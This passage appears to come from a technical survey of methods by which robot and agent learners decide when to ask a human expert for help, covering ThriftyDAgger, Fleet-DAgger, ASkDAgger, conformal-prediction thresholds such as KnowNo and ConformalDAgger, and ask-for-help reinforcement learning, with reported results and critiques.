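In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. A person gave 30 demonstrations and then helped by keyboard during 10,000 steps of training, with α at 0.01. The table leaves out the initial demonstrations:

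| Method | Interventions | Expert's actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best learner, but the person performed 42 per cent of the steps although the budget was 1 per cent. By LazyDAgger's measure of burden, ThriftyDAgger burdened the expert less than SafeDAgger only if one switch of control takes as long as about five actions. ThriftyDAgger's learner also had about four times as much new data as LazyDAgger's, so its higher success rate doesn't prove that its requests were better timed. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because a version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty score received 2,555 expert actions, more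 than HG-DAgger's learner did, and succeeded only 49 times.

A real surgical robot had to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. Without help, the ThriftyDAgger learner succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and the HG-DAgger learner in 10, a difference too small to show which is better. A cloned policy never succeeded. With help available, both interactive methods succeeded in every trial.

The user study is the best evidence for ThriftyDAgger because it measured how the requests affected people. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task while playing a memory game with cards. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants also found more pairs of cards (33, compared with 21 and 18) and answered fewer calls for help (about 8, compared with 10 and 22). With HG-DAgger, participants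 watched all three robots and had no card game, but the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks. Participants found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more frustrating than ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger.

Hoque and colleagues didn't vary α in these experiments and list that as future work. They show that an α of 1 per cent worked, but not whether 0.5 or 3 per cent would have been better.

### A competent learner that keeps asking

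Some states always exceed a threshold set at a quantile of the novelty scores. If training makes every score ten times smaller, the threshold also becomes ten times smaller, and the same 10 states in every 1,000 exceed it. Cai and colleagues, whose own method did better than ThriftyDAgger in simulation, object that a preset rate doesn't adjust as the learner becomes proficient, and Luijkx and colleagues make the same criticism.

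A preset rate can also be too low. Without help, the driving program from the previous section would get 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. If it may ask about only 10 of the 1,000, it will make at least 40 mistakes, even if it ranks the decisions perfectly by how much they need help.

Hoque and colleagues suggest that α could change over time. It could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available, and higher during training than afterwards. This is a reasonable partial answer, but someone has to judge when the learner performs well enough for a lower rate.

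The rate isn't strictly fixed in practice, either. The thresholds come from all the states visited so far, so a learner that no longer gets into awkward situations should exceed them less often. This may be what happened in the cable task, where requests per attempt fell from 27 in 21 attempts during training to 6 in 15 afterward. In the ring task, requests per attempt rose from 84 in 86 to 27 in 20. Some of those later requests must have been useful, because the learner alone still failed about a quarter of the time. The objection seems right about the rule, but how much it matters depends on the task.

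An agent can also ask for help much more or less often than its nominal budget specifies. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) tested a language-model agent that could call on a more powerful model. When a threshold on each state's score was set for a nominal request rate of 30 per cent, the agent asked on about 16 per cent of its steps in one type of task and 67 per cent in another. In the first type, it completed 42.5 per cent of tasks with 1.8 interventions per task. With random requests at the same nominal rate, it completed 50 per cent but used 2.9 interventions per task. A requester trained to decide when to ask completed 62.5 per cent with about one.

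### Ranking robots for a few people

When there are many robots and few people to help them, the system must decide which robot needs help most. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends anyone who is free to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. They must stay for a minimum time, so that people don't keep switching between robots. All the robots learn from every intervention.

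Hoque and colleagues recommend ranking robots that have fallen or got stuck first, then the most uncertain ones, then those most likely to fall soon. At the start of training, though, the ranking leaves fallen robots where they are, so that people can spend their time demonstrating the task instead of picking up robots that will soon fall again.

To compare rankings, they define the return on human effort as

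(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

for M people and N robots. With 10 people and 100 robots, 500 successes for 49 units of human time give a return of 1.0, and 400 successes for 24 units give 1.6. The second fleet gets the higher score although it did less work. This is fair if a failed attempt costs nothing but time, but it would be a poor measure for self-driving taxis.

In three simulated tasks with 100 robots and 10 programs acting as experts, the recommended ranking achieved a return up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. Its advantage was less clear after the demonstrations stopped. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube, the learner trained with random priorities then succeeded 7,360 times, while the one trained with the recommended ranking succeeded 6,033 times after receiving about the same amount of human time.

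The lead was also small in a physical test, where two people helped four robot arms push blocks. Hoque and colleagues think this was partly because people chose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which raised the robots' uncertainty, as at the fork in the road.

Ranking still relies on thresholds. Uncertainty or risk below its cut-off gives a robot no priority, and Hoque and colleagues set these cut-offs by hand, at 0.05 or 0.15 for uncertainty, depending on the task, and 0.5 for risk. The cut-offs matter mainly when someone is free, because they decide whether that person goes to a robot that may be doing fine. When everyone is busy, the number of people limits the help. Adding people helps only up to a point. In two simulated walking tasks, 50 people achieved about the same as 25, and 10 gave the highest return on effort.

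### Verdicts on the learner's plan

When an expert takes control, nobody finds out whether the learner's own action would have worked. In ASkDAgger, the learner instead shows its plan when it asks for help. For example, a robot arm might mark on a camera image where it would grasp a bolt and where it would insert it. The expert either approves the plan or rejects it and marks the right places.

Luijkx and colleagues use these verdicts to retrain the learner. An approved plan becomes a demonstration that the expert didn't have to give. A rejected plan can also become a demonstration if it would have been correct for a different command. For example, if the robot was told to take the red bolt but planned to take the green one, the expert can store the plan as the right answer to "take the green bolt". Retraining also gives extra weight to recent mistakes that the learner made with confidence.

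The verdicts also set the threshold, through a procedure called S-Aware Gating. The user chooses a target for one of three quantities: sensitivity, specificity or the success rate of learner and expert together. Before each decision, the program recalculates the threshold:

1. It takes the most recent scores and verdicts, going back far enough to include a minimum number of relevant ones. For a sensitivity target, these are rejected plans.
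2. It corrects the older scores for changes during training. If scores have been falling by 0.002 per episode, a score of 0.50 from 50 episodes ago becomes 0.40.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of failure at each score.
4. Where the learner acted without asking, there is no verdict, so the program draws one at random from the curve. If the curve puts the chance of failure at 5 per cent, it records a failure one time in 20.
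5. It finds the threshold that would have met the target on the real and filled-in verdicts together.
6. It repeats the last two steps several times and uses the median threshold.

The learner also asks at random with a fixed probability p, whatever its score. Without these requests, nearly all the verdicts would come from states with high scores, and the curve would be a guess everywhere else. Random requests also catch some failures that the threshold misses, so step 5 has to allow for them. If a share g of failures lie above the threshold, the overall sensitivity is

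g + p(1 − g)

If the target is 90 per cent and p is 0.2, the threshold has to catch only 87.5 per cent of failures, because random requests will catch a fifth of the rest. If the recent failures have scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, any threshold between 0.20 and 0.35 catches seven of the eight, or exactly 87.5 per cent.

Random requests also limit the targets a user can choose. Sensitivity can't go below p, and specificity can't go above 1 − p because the learner will ask about a fraction p of its correct plans anyway.

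### How well the gate holds its target

Luijkx and colleagues tested the gate most thoroughly on recognising handwritten digits, where each experiment is cheap enough to repeat many times. The learner asked for the correct label when its uncertainty was above the threshold, and at random for 10 per cent of the images. They tried nine targets for each of the three quantities, with ten repetitions, and also removed parts of the procedure:

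| Target sensitivity | Full procedure | Without filled-in verdicts | Without corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.7% | 23.6% | 44.8% |
| 70% | 69.5% | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 62.8% | 88.0% |

The full procedure came within a percentage point of every target in the table. The filled-in verdicts matter most. Without them, the program has few recorded failures at low scores, so it sets the threshold too high and the learner misses errors. The random requests and the curve together largely solve this problem of unseen errors here.

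But holding the sensitivity at 90 per cent doesn't make the score better at ranking decisions. The figures that Luijkx and colleagues report imply a specificity of about 55 per cent at that target, averaged over training. The learner therefore asked about nearly half of the digits it would have got right, and only a small share of those requests were random.

The robot experiments used a target sensitivity of 90 per cent and random requests at 20 per cent. In four simulated tasks, a robot arm picked up and placed objects in response to worded commands, with a program acting as the expert. The gate kept sensitivity at its target in all four. After 300 demonstrations, the ASkDAgger learners did at least as well as learners trained with SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and better than them with objects that had not appeared in their training commands. They also needed the expert to show the right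 action far less often.

Most of these gains don't come from the gate. Learners that used the same gate but didn't reuse their own plans also did worse on the new objects, and Luijkx and colleagues attribute the difference to the rejected plans that the expert relabelled. The effort saved depends on how hard it is to approve a plan. If approving one takes as much effort as showing the right action, the methods perform about equally for the same effort, except on the new objects.

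In a real-world test, a robot arm learned to insert bolts of four colours into seven positions on a 3D-printed engine. Over 150 demonstrations, the gate kept to its target, and the robot and expert together had a high success rate while the robot was still learning. The person took 3.7 seconds on average to approve a plan and 7.0 seconds to show the right action. Including the time for the robot to compute, move and reset, an approval took about 37 seconds and a demonstration about 40, so approvals hardly shortened the session, although they may have made it less tiring. Luijkx and colleagues didn't measure mental effort and recommend a study with participants.

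The method needs an expert who can judge a plan before the robot carries it out, so it works for choosing a bolt but not for steering a car several times a second.

### Requests that fall as the learner improves

Unlike a fixed request rate, a target success rate lets the learner ask less often as it improves. Suppose the target is 90 per cent and the learner alone is right in 80 of every 100 decisions. Its requests then have to cover 10 of the 20 decisions it would get wrong. Once it is right in 90 of every 100 by itself, it no longer needs to ask, and only the random requests remain. In the digit experiments, the request rate fell to this minimum.

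The drawback is that the learner stops asking once its average success rate reaches the target, even where it is very uncertain. A robot will then go ahead with a plan that it scores as almost certain to fail. This mode also assumes that the expert is always right.

A sensitivity target avoids the first problem, since the learner keeps trying to catch the same share of its failures however rare they become. But as failures become rarer, the threshold depends on older evidence. In the robot experiments, the program needed at least 15 rejected plans. If the learner fails once in 100 decisions and the expert sees 90 per cent of the failures, collecting 15 rejections takes about 1,670 decisions. By then, the learner will have changed a great deal since some of those rejections.

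### The number a person still chooses

| Method | Main number to choose | Value in the experiments | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Share of takeovers to average | Last 25% | Use of the average |
| ThriftyDAgger | Request rate | 1% | Median risk for handing back control |
| Fleet-DAgger | Cut-offs for uncertainty and risk | 0.05 or 0.15, and 0.5 | Number of people, minimum time with a robot |
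| ASkDAgger | Target sensitivity, specificity or success rate | 90% sensitivity on the robots | 20% random requests, at least 15 rejected plans |

Some of these numbers are much easier to choose than a variance threshold. If a robot makes 3,000 decisions an hour and its operator can answer 30 requests an hour, the request rate is 1 per cent. A factory that can accept one misplaced bolt in 20 has a target success rate of 95 per cent. ASkDAgger's other settings also seem fairly easy to reuse across tasks, since Luijkx and colleagues used the same ones for all four simulated tasks and the engine.

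HG-DAgger requires the least from its user, because it sets the threshold mainly from when that person chose to take over. Supervisors with different tolerances for risk would therefore produce different thresholds for the same car.

A request rate reflects the expert's time and a target success rate reflects the number of errors, but neither weighs the expert's time against the harm errors do. Choosing between a sensitivity of 90 and 98 per cent still requires deciding roughly how many needless requests are acceptable to avoid one error. The targets in ASkDAgger are also only estimates from recent verdicts. The gate held them closely in these experiments, but it does not guarantee an error rate.

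## Thresholds set by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can guarantee a maximum error rate, which ASkDAgger's gate can't. The designer chooses a tolerated error rate α, and the method calculates a threshold that keeps the correct action among the learner's candidates at least 1 − α of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal assumptions about the data. A learner that retrains on its expert's answers can easily violate the assumptions about the data.

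### Ranking a new case among the old ones

The designer first collects n calibration cases. Each is a state the learner did not train on, paired with the correct action. The usual procedure, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain it in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, has three steps:

1. Give each case a score that is high when the model is badly wrong. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct action.
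2. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cut, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. In a new state, score every available action the same way and keep those at or below the cut.

With n = 100 and α = 0.15, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 85.85, which rounds up to 86, so the threshold is the 86th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the learner keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.30. Behind the slow lorry, the driving program gave 0.55 to the left lane, 0.40 to the middle and 0.05 to the right, so it keeps the left and middle lanes and asks the expert to choose between them. If it had given 0.80 to the middle lane, it would keep only that lane and act without asking.

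The proof ranks the 100 calibration scores together with the still unknown score of the correct action in the new state. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 101st. The learner keeps the correct action whenever that rank is 86 or lower, so the probability of keeping it is 86/101, or 85.1 per cent. Ties can only raise this probability. With the 85th smallest score as the cut, the probability would be 85/101, or 84.2 per cent, which is why the formula uses n + 1 instead of n.

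The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 101 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The model does not have to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the learner then keeps a large random selection of actions, so it would ask almost all the time.

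A lower α requires more calibration data. Six calibration cases are enough to set a threshold when α = 0.15, but 99 are needed when α = 0.01. With fewer cases, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of scores, and the learner has to keep every action.

### A robot that offers a shortlist

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The language model generates four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The options are labelled with letters, and the model chooses among them. The probability it gives each letter is used as its confidence in that option. KnowNo compares letters because the probability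 of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.

The robot keeps the options that pass the cut. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the person the remaining options and asks them to choose. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* contrasts this rule with an uncalibrated confidence threshold. The rule still uses a threshold, since the robot asks whenever the second most probable option's probability reaches 1 minus the cut, but the calibration cases determine the threshold's value.

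If the correct option is on the shortlist, the robot either carries it out directly or gets it from the person. The plan can therefore fail only when the correct option is missing, which happens at most a fraction α of the time. This assumes that the person always answers correctly. For the whole task to succeed at the same rate, the robot must also recognise the objects and be physically able to carry out the plan.

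A task with several steps needs a different calibration, because each step depends on the ones before it and the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one case and score it by its worst step, the one where the correct action had the lowest probability. A threshold that includes the correct action at that step also includes it at all the others. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses the same score and also fine-tunes the language model.

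Ren and colleagues ran two main tests on real robots. In one, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed instructions that were often ambiguous. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options to the shortlist, most probable first, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. They tuned that total in simulation so that both methods planned equally well and could be compared fairly on how much help the robots asked for.

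| Task | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for planning in both tests and needed less help than the simpler rule. It completed only 76 per cent of the kitchen tasks because the robot couldn't always carry out a correct plan. It also asked for help often, at least once in 92 per cent of trials in the sorting test.

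In simulation, where an arm rearranged blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closer overall to its 85 per cent target than the alternatives, as expected, because the test scenarios came from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues also replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained. With this worse model, planning success, measured this time without the robot, stayed at 87 per cent, but the help rate rose from 67 to 86 per cent.

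### What an average can hide

The guarantee covers the success rate over all situations together. Suppose 80 per cent of a robot's instructions are clear and 20 per cent are vague, and the shortlist contains the correct action for 95 per cent of the clear ones but only 45 per cent of the vague ones. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 85 per cent, so the robot meets an 85 per cent target while failing on most vague instructions. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that shortlists built this way tend to fall short of the target on hard groups of cases and exceed it on easy ones.

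The rate also covers decisions the robot makes with help. In the kitchen, out of every 100 tasks, KnowNo acted alone in 33 and produced 13 wrong plans. If all 13 came from tasks where it didn't ask for help, it was wrong in about two-fifths of those tasks. Ren and colleagues don't report how many did, so this is the worst case, but a user who takes 87 per cent as the reliability of the robot's unaided decisions may be badly mistaken.

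The guaranteed rate is also an average over calibration sets, but a designer has only one set, and it may be an unlucky one. With 100 cases and α = 0.15, the true rate for any one set will usually be between 78 and 91 per cent. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by using 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that 99 per cent of calibration sets would give at least the target rate. For a target of 85 per cent, this means calibrating with an α of about 0.11.

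Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether such robots ask at the right moments. Their dataset, *AmbiK*, has 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with an ambiguous version and a clear one. They calibrated KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 100 instructions and tested them on 800, with four language models. The robot typically either always asked or never asked, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. When the ambiguity was about which object to use, the shortlists overlapped with the truly ambiguous objects by less than 20 per cent. In most cases, having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" captured what the user wanted more often than the conformal methods did.

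When Ivanova and colleagues repeated the KnowNo experiment on its original, simpler data, their results were consistent with the published ones. The method therefore seems to work as described, but on the harder dataset the language models' probabilities didn't separate ambiguous instructions from clear ones, and no choice of threshold can fix that. The tested models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models) are several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

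### When the learner retrains

KnowNo's language model stays the same after calibration. A learner that retrains on the expert's answers gives different probabilities and reaches different states, so its old calibration scores no longer come from the same distribution as its new ones. The ranking argument starts by assuming that they do, so it no longer holds.

One response is to calibrate once and give up the coverage guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets a threshold on the distance from the expert's data, using states that the first version of the learner visited. This calibration needs no expert labels. The threshold stays fixed, so as the expert's data grow, more states fall within it and the learner asks for help less often. Recalibrating would probably prevent that decline, because the threshold would shrink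 along with the distances, much as ThriftyDAgger's does. The coverage guarantee would hold only for a fixed policy with exchangeable states, so in practice the conformal step provides a sensible starting value for the threshold.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) recalibrate instead. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, a robot arm's policy proposes 10 movements, a learned simulator predicts their outcomes, and a vision-language model judges which outcome fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as one of the options. If a single movement passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks a question in words, such as which bin the user meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to take over and correct the movement, then learns from the correction. The robot can therefore ask for the kind of help it needs, which a single uncertainty score doesn't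 allow.

When putting a cup in a bin, the robot needed a person on 6 per cent of steps, compared with 10 per cent for HG-DAgger and 16 per cent for EnsembleDAgger. When inserting a block, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 per cent. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of intervention, which makes their method look better than it is if answering takes longer than one step. After learning from the corrections, the robot succeeded in 85 per cent of the cup trials, which was its target, and somewhat less often with the block. The retrained policy proposed different movements, so someone presumably had to judge them when Yuan and colleagues recalibrated.

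### Adjusting the interval after every answer

The expert's preferences may also change. Suppose a person teaches a robot to wipe a whiteboard in a straight line and later decides that a zigzag works better. The models in an ensemble trained on straight lines all still predict a straight line, so the ensemble's variance stays low and the robot doesn't ask.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use the expert's latest answers to detect such changes. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each number in the learner's proposed action, such as the hand's next position. It widens the interval when the expert's action falls outside and narrows it when the expert's action falls inside. If q is the distance from the proposed action to the edge of the interval, the basic rule is

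q_(t+1) = q_t + γ(err_t − α)

where err_t is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval at step t and 0 if it was inside, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss adds 0.009 to q and a hit subtracts 0.001. The interval therefore settles where there is one miss for every nine hits, whatever caused the misses.

This rule doesn't require exchangeable cases. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the average miss rate differs from α by (q_(T+1) − q_1)/(γT). The interval can't grow without limit, because once it is wider than the largest possible error, misses stop and it shrinks. So the numerator stays bounded while T grows, and the difference goes to zero.

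But the rule needs the expert's action at every step. Zhao and colleagues adapt it to an expert who labels only some steps:

q_(t+1) = q_t + (γ_t / p_t)(err_t − α) obs_t

Here obs_t is 1 if the expert gave an action and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the probability of receiving one. If the expert gives no action, q doesn't change. If p_t is 0.2, the update happens on one step in five but is five times as large, so its average size is the same as with constant feedback. Dividing by p_t also corrects for the learner receiving expert actions mostly in states where it asks. An action from a state where one was unlikely gets more weight because it also represents similar states that the expert didn't label.

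If γ is constant, the largest possible error is B and the probability of feedback is never below p, the guarantee is

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (B + γ/p) / (γT)

With B = 1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.2, the right-hand side is 25/T. The miss rate is therefore within 0.25 percentage points of α after 10,000 steps, but only within 25 points after 100 steps, which is almost no guarantee. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robots work for a limited time, and ConformalDAgger resets its intervals at the start of each episode. Hou, Park and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading*. They state the result as an average over which labels happen to arrive, and they require the feedback probability to stay above some positive minimum, so the learner has no guarantee if it never asks and the expert never steps in.

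### A cup that moves and a zigzag wipe

ConformalDAgger uses conformal prediction to calibrate its uncertainty score, but it asks for help when the interval is wider than a threshold τ that Zhao and colleagues tuned by hand. They set τ to 0.06 in simulation and 0.07 on the robot so that the learner would rarely ask before anything changed.

The score is also unusual because, at any given moment, the interval has the same width in every state. The score therefore measures how far the learner's recent actions were from the expert's, not how unfamiliar the current state is. A learner that meets an unfamiliar obstacle won't ask about it until the expert has corrected a few actions.

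In the simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and after several episodes a simulated expert began to prefer a different goal. The expert also stepped in at random on 20 per cent of steps, and these interventions accounted for nearly all the help before the change. In the episode when the goal changed, the ConformalDAgger learner received help on about 60 per cent of steps, compared with about 30 per cent for EnsembleDAgger, and it then learned the new goal faster. LazyDAgger asked more often than ConformalDAgger. When the expert didn't change, the methods performed about equally, and when only the robot's starting position changed, ConformalDAgger did about as well as EnsembleDAgger. Its advantage was specific to a changing expert, as you would expect from a score based on recent disagreement.

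On a real robot arm, a person gave 50 demonstrations of wiping in a straight line and then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger's requests for help rose to about 35 time steps in total, while those of EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger rose only slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that EnsembleDAgger had low uncertainty where the expert's behaviour had changed because the demonstrations varied little once the sponge touched the board. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger robot wiped in a more distinct zigzag, which they judged by looking at the paths.

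In both experiments the researchers knew p_t, because they fixed the rate at which the expert gave help the learner had not asked for at 20 per cent. On the real robot, the interface kept to this rate by prompting the person at random. Normally, people step in when something looks wrong, and nobody knows the probability that they will. If the learner assumes 20 per cent and the real figure is 5 per cent in some states, the rule gives mistakes in those states a quarter of the weight they should have.

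In simulation, the miss rate stayed reasonably good for values of the threshold τ from 0.03 to 0.15, but at 0.03 the learner needed help on 70 to 80 per cent of steps even before the expert changed. At 0.18 and above, the learner could fail to detect the change and had to rely on the expert to step in. The step size also matters. Zhao and colleagues scaled it to the largest recent error, with a multiplier of 0.6 in simulation and 0.15 on the robot. In a test on Amazon share prices, where the program was given one true price in ten, a multiplier of 1 made the intervals much wider than multipliers of 0.1 or 0.01 did.

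Later work extends this approach. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, add prior knowledge to the updates while keeping the long-run guarantee. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a learner that must either predict or ask at each step, so nobody checks the predictions it uses. It asks at random, as ASkDAgger's learner does on some steps, and uses the answers to estimate how well each possible threshold would have done. Over T decisions, it asks on an average fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10 per cent for 1,000 decisions and 1 per cent for a million. The expected shortfall from the target shrinks at the same rate. The predictions are sets of labels, so a robot would still need a rule for turning a set into one action.

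### Limiting false alarms instead of failures

Several recent systems use conformal prediction to set off an alarm when a robot is failing, and a robot could use this alarm to call for help. *SAFE* (2025) does this for vision-language-action models. It records a failure score throughout a set of successful runs, then sets a threshold for each moment of the task so that at most a share α of new successful runs will set off the alarm at any point. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) also uses a threshold that varies over time. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simpler, more cautious version with one constant threshold based on the highest score in each successful run.

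These detectors use α to limit needless alarms, which take up the expert's time, whereas KnowNo uses it to limit failures and lets the number of requests vary. The detectors' guarantee does not limit missed failures, so whether the alarm catches failures depends entirely on the score. An alarm that went off at random in 10 per cent of runs would satisfy the guarantee for α = 0.1 and miss 90 per cent of failures. The advantage of limiting needless alarms is that setting the threshold takes only successful runs, although training the score may still require failed ones, as it does in *SAFE*.

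Small departures from the procedure also weaken the guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) offers a conformal threshold to replace manual tuning but omits the n + 1 correction, and so describes its error level as approximate. With 20 calibration runs and α = 0.1, the correction would raise the threshold from the 18th smallest score to the 19th. Without it, the expected false alarm rate is 3 in 21, or about 14 per cent, instead of at most 10 per cent.

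### Choosing α, the score and the calibration cases

The designer still has to choose α. Ren and colleagues used 15 and 25 per cent, and Yuan and colleagues used 15. Neither group set its figure by weighing the burden of a request against the harm of an error, as the cost rule would require. A failure rate of 15 per cent may be acceptable for a robot that puts away cups, but not for one that handles medicines. The designer also can't know how many requests a given α will produce until the robot is tested, as the switch to GPT-3.5 showed.

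The score largely determines how often the robot asks for help. Yuan and colleagues compared several scores while keeping the target the same. When the vision-language model reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, the robot asked for clarification nearly all the time. The robot met the target with far fewer questions when the model first listed what the user might mean and then judged the movements under each meaning. The score also defines what counts as success. If someone asks for a soda and either Coke or Sprite will do, KnowNo's calibration requires only one of them to be on the shortlist. Yuan and colleagues require both so that the user can choose, and this makes the robot more likely to ask.

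The calibration cases are probably the hardest choice, because the guarantee applies only to situations like them. Half of the 80 instructions that Yuan and colleagues used were ambiguous. If only one in ten instructions from real users is ambiguous, the robot's threshold is calibrated for the wrong mixture. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its cases from the person it will work for, which would make the mixture more realistic. In their experiments, labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for 400 multi-step ones. Each new user would have to spend about as long, and might have to do it again when their habits change.

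## Learning when to ask

A learner can also learn when to ask for help the way it learns any other action, from rewards or examples. Its designers then don't have to pick a threshold on an uncertainty score, but they do have to decide how much to penalize each request, what counts as a good request, or which examples the learner should copy. These decisions affect how often the learner asks as much as a threshold does, and they can be harder to change later.

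### A price on each request

The most direct method adds "ask the expert" to the learner's list of actions. Colin Vandenhof's master's thesis, *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this ask-for-help reinforcement learning. A request has the same fixed cost in every state, and the learner estimates an action value for asking, as it does for every other action.

Suppose a robot reaches a junction where one corridor leads to a reward of 10 and the other to a dead end worth nothing. The robot picks the right corridor 70 per cent of the time, so acting alone earns 7 on average. The expert always knows the way, so asking earns 10 minus the penalty for asking. The robot learns to ask when the penalty is 2, because asking then earns 8, and to act alone when the penalty is 4, because asking then earns only 6. The one-step cost rule gives the same answers, because the robot's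 30 per cent chance of error is above 2/10 but below 4/10.

With more than one step, learned values can lead the robot to ask at one junction and act alone at another where its chance of error is the same, which a threshold on the chance of error can't do. Suppose two such junctions come in a row, with the goal behind the second, and a wrong turn at either ends the attempt. If each request subtracts 2.5, the robot asks at the second junction, because asking is worth 7.5 there and acting alone is worth 7. At the first junction, a correct turn leads to a position worth 7.5, so asking is worth 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 and acting alone is worth 0.7 × 7.5 = 5.25. The robot therefore acts alone there. A wrong turn at the first junction loses less, because the robot would still have had 2.5 deducted for asking at the second.

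The example leaves out what the robot learns from an answer. Once the expert has pointed left, the robot may not need to ask again. Vandenhof's algorithm, VOE/Q, therefore estimates the value of information when choosing between an ordinary action and a request. In a maze and in the Atari game Freeway, it outperformed the methods it was compared with, and access to a teacher brought more reward than standard reinforcement learning alone.

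A learner can only approximate the benefit of asking for help, even when the designer sets an exact penalty for each request. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem in which the learner sees its reward only if it accepts a penalty for the information. The paper finds that calculating the long-term value of that information is intractable even for a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts.

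### Training without the expert

A learner that treats asking as an action has to practise asking, which takes up the expert's time during training. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with HULA, a learner that trains without the expert and asks for help only after training, when it is unsure how the task will turn out.

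Its uncertainty score is the variance of the return, which is the total discounted reward from the current state onwards. An ordinary action value Q is the average return. HULA also learns M, the average of the squared return, and calculates

variance = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)²

The learner updates M much as it updates Q, by moving it towards

r² + 2γ r Q(s′, a′) + γ² M(s′, a′)

This target comes from squaring r + γR′, where R′ is the return from the next state. (The version that Singi and colleagues print has no r in the middle term, apparently by mistake.)

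Suppose a robot between two traps reaches a goal worth 10 half the time and otherwise gets nothing. Then Q is 5, M is 50 and the variance is 25. In a safe corridor where it always earns 5, Q is also 5, but M is 25 and the variance is zero. With a variance threshold of 10, the robot asks for help between the traps and acts alone in the corridor. HULA's variance measures how much the outcome itself varies, so it can stay high however long the learner trains. The variance in RCMP shrinks with experience because it measures disagreement among several estimates of the same value.

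The weakness of this score is that it is as low for certain failure as for certain success. The variance is 4.75 whether the robot reaches the goal 5 per cent or 95 per cent of the time. The robot would not ask for help in either case, though the expert could help far more in the first. Singi and colleagues argue that help makes less difference when the learner is certain of the outcome, but that is true only if the outcome is good.

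HULA was tested in three small grid worlds. In two of them the floor was slippery, so the learner moved in its chosen direction with a probability of 0.45 and otherwise in a random one. The expert's moves never slipped, which made its help more valuable than advice from a person who knew the map but would slip as often as the learner. In the third grid, the learner saw only the 5 by 5 squares around it and couldn't tell some places apart, while the expert saw the whole grid.

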